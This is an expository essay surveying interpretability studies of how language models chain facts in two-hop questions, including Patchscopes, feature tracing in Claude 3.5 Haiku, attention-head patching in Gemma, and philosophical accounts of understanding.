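Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked what goes wrong when a model knows both facts but can't chain them. They used Patchscopes on six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could still answer when they removed the song, or when they removed the word "performer". They then compared the chained questions each model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both single facts. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, each stage first appeared on average at these layers:

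| Stage | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The stages came in the expected order when the model was right, but when it was wrong, information tended to leave "Imagine" before the bridge entity was readable there. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers measured the middle stage. In one test, they blocked the route between the two words. For right answers, a block counted only if the model lost the answer, but for wrong answers any change in the text counted, which is easier to produce.

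The bridge entity was generally readable less often when the model answered wrongly, but the difference varied between models. In Llama 2 7B the rate fell from 56% for right answers to 41% for wrong ones, while in Llama 3 8B it was 46% for both. The rate for wrong answers was at least 41% in all six models, so a model can evidently represent Lennon and still fail to give the answer, Yoko Ono.

If the first hop finishes too late, giving the network another pass through its earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tried this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, at the same word of the same prompt, then letting the computation continue. This back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's activation was copied. A looped network does something similar with all its activations.

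The result supports the idea that facts can be stored in layers the computation has already passed. But the researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a question as rescued if any pair worked. With 32 layers there are almost 500 pairs, so some rescues could be due to chance. They could estimate how many by counting how often the same search produces some other plausible name, such as another musician's spouse.

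### From Dallas to Austin

The tests described so far used fairly small open models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, built from 30 million features, which are units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features strengthened which others. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with features for "capital" to make the word "Austin" more likely.

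The substitute only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the result on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and Claude named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued the prompt with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

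A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". However, Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so the swap shows that Claude can get from a state to its capital by this route, but not how much the route contributed to the original answer, "Austin". The researchers also chose how strongly to activate the new features, and sometimes had to activate them more strongly when the new place wasn't a US state.

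The prompt about Oakland also called for a capital, so the California features might have brought "Sacramento" with them. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Google's Gemma 2 27B that avoids this problem. The model has to continue lists of pairs, such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the next word is "Ottawa". The prompt doesn't name the countries or say that the second city in each pair is a capital. Other lists pair places with telephone calling codes.

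The experimenters copied the output of only two attention heads from a calling-code list into a capital-city list. Attention heads are small parts of an attention layer that each carry particular information between words. In one version of the experiment, the capital of the country from the calling-code list became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and reached its top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the copying, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Continuing a list of calling codes does not require working out a capital, so the copied output very probably represented the country itself. A 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma had only a weaker and noisier form of this mechanism.

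We don't know how common such steps are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The Dallas prompt is an example of what Claude can do, and Claude may process other questions about places differently.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

All these experiments treat a network as working through the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* challenges this with questions of up to four hops. Its researchers took questions that a model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop, and used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

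| Hops | First bridge entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| 3 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| 4 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

Biran and colleagues found that in two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears in the network well before the answer. In four-hop questions, the answer appears before the bridge entities, which couldn't happen if the network had to find each entity before looking up the next.

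The alternative account is that early layers recall many things at once at every word, with different probabilities, based on the text so far. In the question about "Imagine", the early layers at the last word might recall several spouses of famous musicians, including Yoko Ono, before any layer represents Lennon. Attention in later layers then picks the candidate that best fits everything else the network has recalled. A model can fail because its early layers recall too little about the later hops, or because its later layers don't pick the right candidate.

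The researchers compare the early recall to intuition, and they tested whether it affects the answer. They ran each question again with random noise added to the subject's name, and copied single activations from the noisy run into a normal one. The more the probability of the right answer fell, the more that activation had contributed:

effect = P(answer, normal run) − P(answer, one activation replaced)

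In GPT-J, the older and weaker of the two models, replacing early activations at the last few words did more harm than replacing those at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, the last few words mattered much less than the subject.

That difference weakens the challenge to the step-by-step account. Llama 3 may have had the answer among its early guesses and still have relied mostly on information from the subject, where bridge entities become readable. A model can also guess some answers from a question's wording. For example, "United States" is a good guess for any four-hop question that ends by asking for somebody's country of citizenship. The noise affected only the subject's name, so it would not have changed a guess based purely on the rest of the wording, which fits the small effect in Llama 3. Removing the questions that a model can answer without the subject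 would show how much of the inversion remains.

Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that longer chains work like two-hop ones. The account also fits the mixture of methods that other researchers have found, because it would explain a shortcut as a case where the early guess decides the answer.

### Disabling inference and sparing recall

If inference is separate from stored knowledge, it should be possible to damage one and leave the other intact. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tried this with short arguments. In one of them, the premises are that a desk is pink and that any cool desk would have to be pink, and the conclusion is that this desk is cool. They asked the model whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't, because the desk could be pink without being cool.

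They looked for the smallest part of the activations that could support this task. In Qwen3-8B, the activations for each token are a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Let h be that point, μ the average point over unrelated text, and U a set of directions chosen to preserve the model's answers. The researchers then changed h in two ways:

keep only those directions: μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

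remove only those directions: μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

The matrix UUᵀ projects h − μ onto the chosen directions, and I − UUᵀ gives the remainder. At a middle layer, two directions were enough for Qwen3-8B and one was enough for Gemma 4 12B.

Removing these directions reduced the average accuracy of the two models from 99% to 51%, about what guessing would give. Their scores on factual questions, remembering lists of words and simple multiplication didn't change, and their predictions of ordinary text hardly changed. With only these directions kept, the models still judged 99% of the arguments correctly but did no better than chance on the other tasks. The results were similar for arguments made of invented words and for wordings that the researchers hadn't used when choosing the directions.

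This striking separation may not be between inference and storage. The directions come from roughly the first layer where a simple probe can tell valid arguments from invalid ones almost perfectly, so they may hold a verdict that earlier layers have already computed. If so, removing them would erase the verdict but leave the model's ability to reason intact. A single direction carries one number per token, which is enough for a verdict but seems too little for the reasoning behind it. In Gemma, however, the activations group by the form of the argument, so later layers may still do part of the computation.

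Kean and Boix-Adsera did rule out a simpler explanation. The models had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, so the directions might have held only the choice between these two digits. But after the directions were removed, the models could still answer factual questions using the same digits. The exception was Qwen's last tested layer, where the removal disrupted answers to factual questions when the options were digits but not when they were "A" and "B". In that layer, the directions had come to help produce the digits themselves.

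The separation was also less clean for longer deductions, such as whether Hannah is a snick, given that she is a blint and all blints are snicks, among other rules. Performance suffered both when the researchers removed the directions and when they kept only those directions. They don't explain this result. The obvious reading is that such deductions need the same directions and much else.

Even a perfect separation wouldn't show what the separate part does, because a stored table that matched each form of argument with "valid" or "invalid" could also have its own directions. The invented words show that the models hadn't memorised particular arguments, but they could have memorised the test's only eight forms. The task also didn't require any stored facts, since the prompt contained both premises. A closer test of two-hop reasoning would look for directions whose removal stops a model from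 finding the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" but not from recalling either fact alone.

### Three tiers of understanding

Whether this evidence amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They sort the evidence from inside a network by what the network connects.

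| Tier | What the network connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | One thing and the facts about it | Factual recall, and the board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | Many facts and the rule behind them | A circuit for clock arithmetic |

Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that its physical form was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, and Beckmann and Queloz require such an effect before they call a feature a representation.

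The example for the highest tier is a one-layer transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. The network first memorised its training examples and much later began to answer new ones, like the networks that learned to chain invented facts. By then it had found a method. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

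cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Angles wrap around by themselves, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score:

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably. With k = 40 they score −0.61, but other wrong answers, such as 61, score 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high for all five. To test whether the network was using this method, researchers disabled the circuit and measured what the rest of the network could do, then disabled the rest and measured what the circuit could do.

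This is excellent evidence that training can replace a store of answers with a rule. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the network had one layer and was trained on one task. Beckmann and Queloz also point to general-purpose circuits in larger models, including one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to detect when a line of text is nearly full.

They conclude that it's a mistake to think of language models as real versions of Block's machine, which only searches a list. But they think general mechanisms and shortcuts run side by side in the same model, as in the Dallas example. Othello-GPT also seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules will do. We should therefore ask which mechanism handles a given task, rather than whether the model as a whole understands.

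People also compare familiar things from memory and unfamiliar ones by working through premises, so Beckmann and Queloz's view that this mixture distinguishes language models from people is doubtful. Either way, if a model uses a shortcut to answer familiar questions, its success on them is poor evidence of how well it will answer unfamiliar ones.

A two-hop answer could involve all three tiers. The model needs a concept of John Lennon and a fact about his marriage. It may also use a general procedure for taking the answer to one question as the subject of the next, which would count as a principle. Small networks trained from scratch learned such a procedure only for facts they had combined in training, so it was less general than the clock arithmetic.

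### From a used bridge entity to an understood connection

Someone might argue from the internal evidence to understanding like this:

1. While it answers the question about "Imagine", the model represents John Lennon.
2. Its answer depends on that representation.
3. It can use the same representation to answer other questions about Lennon.
4. Anything that joins two facts in this way understands how they are connected.

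Therefore the model understands how "Imagine" is connected to Yoko Ono.

The claim that models represent the bridge entity is the easiest to support, since several methods find the entity in many models. It is also the weakest evidence of inference, because models often represented the entity even when they answered incorrectly. Failing to find the entity doesn't prove much either. Patchscopes often failed to detect it even when the model answered correctly, which could be because the model used a shortcut or because the method is limited.

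Experiments like the one with Texas and California test whether the answer depends on the representation. The main objection is that researchers force the network into a state it would never reach on its own. The result shows what the network does with "California" when someone puts it there, but "Texas" may have played a smaller part in the original answer than this suggests. Suppressing the Dallas features partly answers this objection because it only removes something. When the features were suppressed, Claude still named a state capital, but the wrong one. However, the suppression would also have disrupted any direct link from Dallas to Austin.

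The experiment with calling codes and capitals is the best evidence that models reuse a bridge entity. But it covered only geography, and models handle countries better than other bridge entities. A model that can use "Canada" for any question may still be unable to do the same with a year or an obscure person.

The step from joining facts to understanding their connection is the hardest to defend. A short computer program can find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" by looking up the song in a table of performers, then looking up the result in a table of spouses. The program represents Lennon, its answer depends on him, and with a third table it could give his birthplace, but few people would say that it understands anything.

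Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the program has no concept of Lennon, only a string of letters. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to descriptions and photographs of the bridge, which the string doesn't do for Lennon. This difference is real, but it comes from everything else the model connects with Lennon. It would exist even if the model never joined two facts, so evidence about joining facts does little to support it.

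Grimm's account suggests a stricter test: someone who understands the connection should be able to say that if David Bowie had performed "Imagine", the answer would be Bowie's spouse. The swap from Texas to California is similar, but the researchers made that change themselves and the model only had to continue from it. The model would also have to draw the right conclusion when the supposition is stated in words, and models have had trouble with premises such as "Paris is in Italy".

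If a model can also do that, the conclusion seems fair for a two-hop question, because the only thing to understand is that the person who performed the song is the person whose spouse we want. Understanding a proof takes more, because a reader can use the result of one line in the next and still have no idea why the author wanted it.

That would require a network to represent an aim, and Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case of this in verse. Claude followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. Choosing a rhyme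 in advance is much simpler than planning a proof, in which each aim serves a larger one, but it shows that a model can plan how a line will end before writing it.
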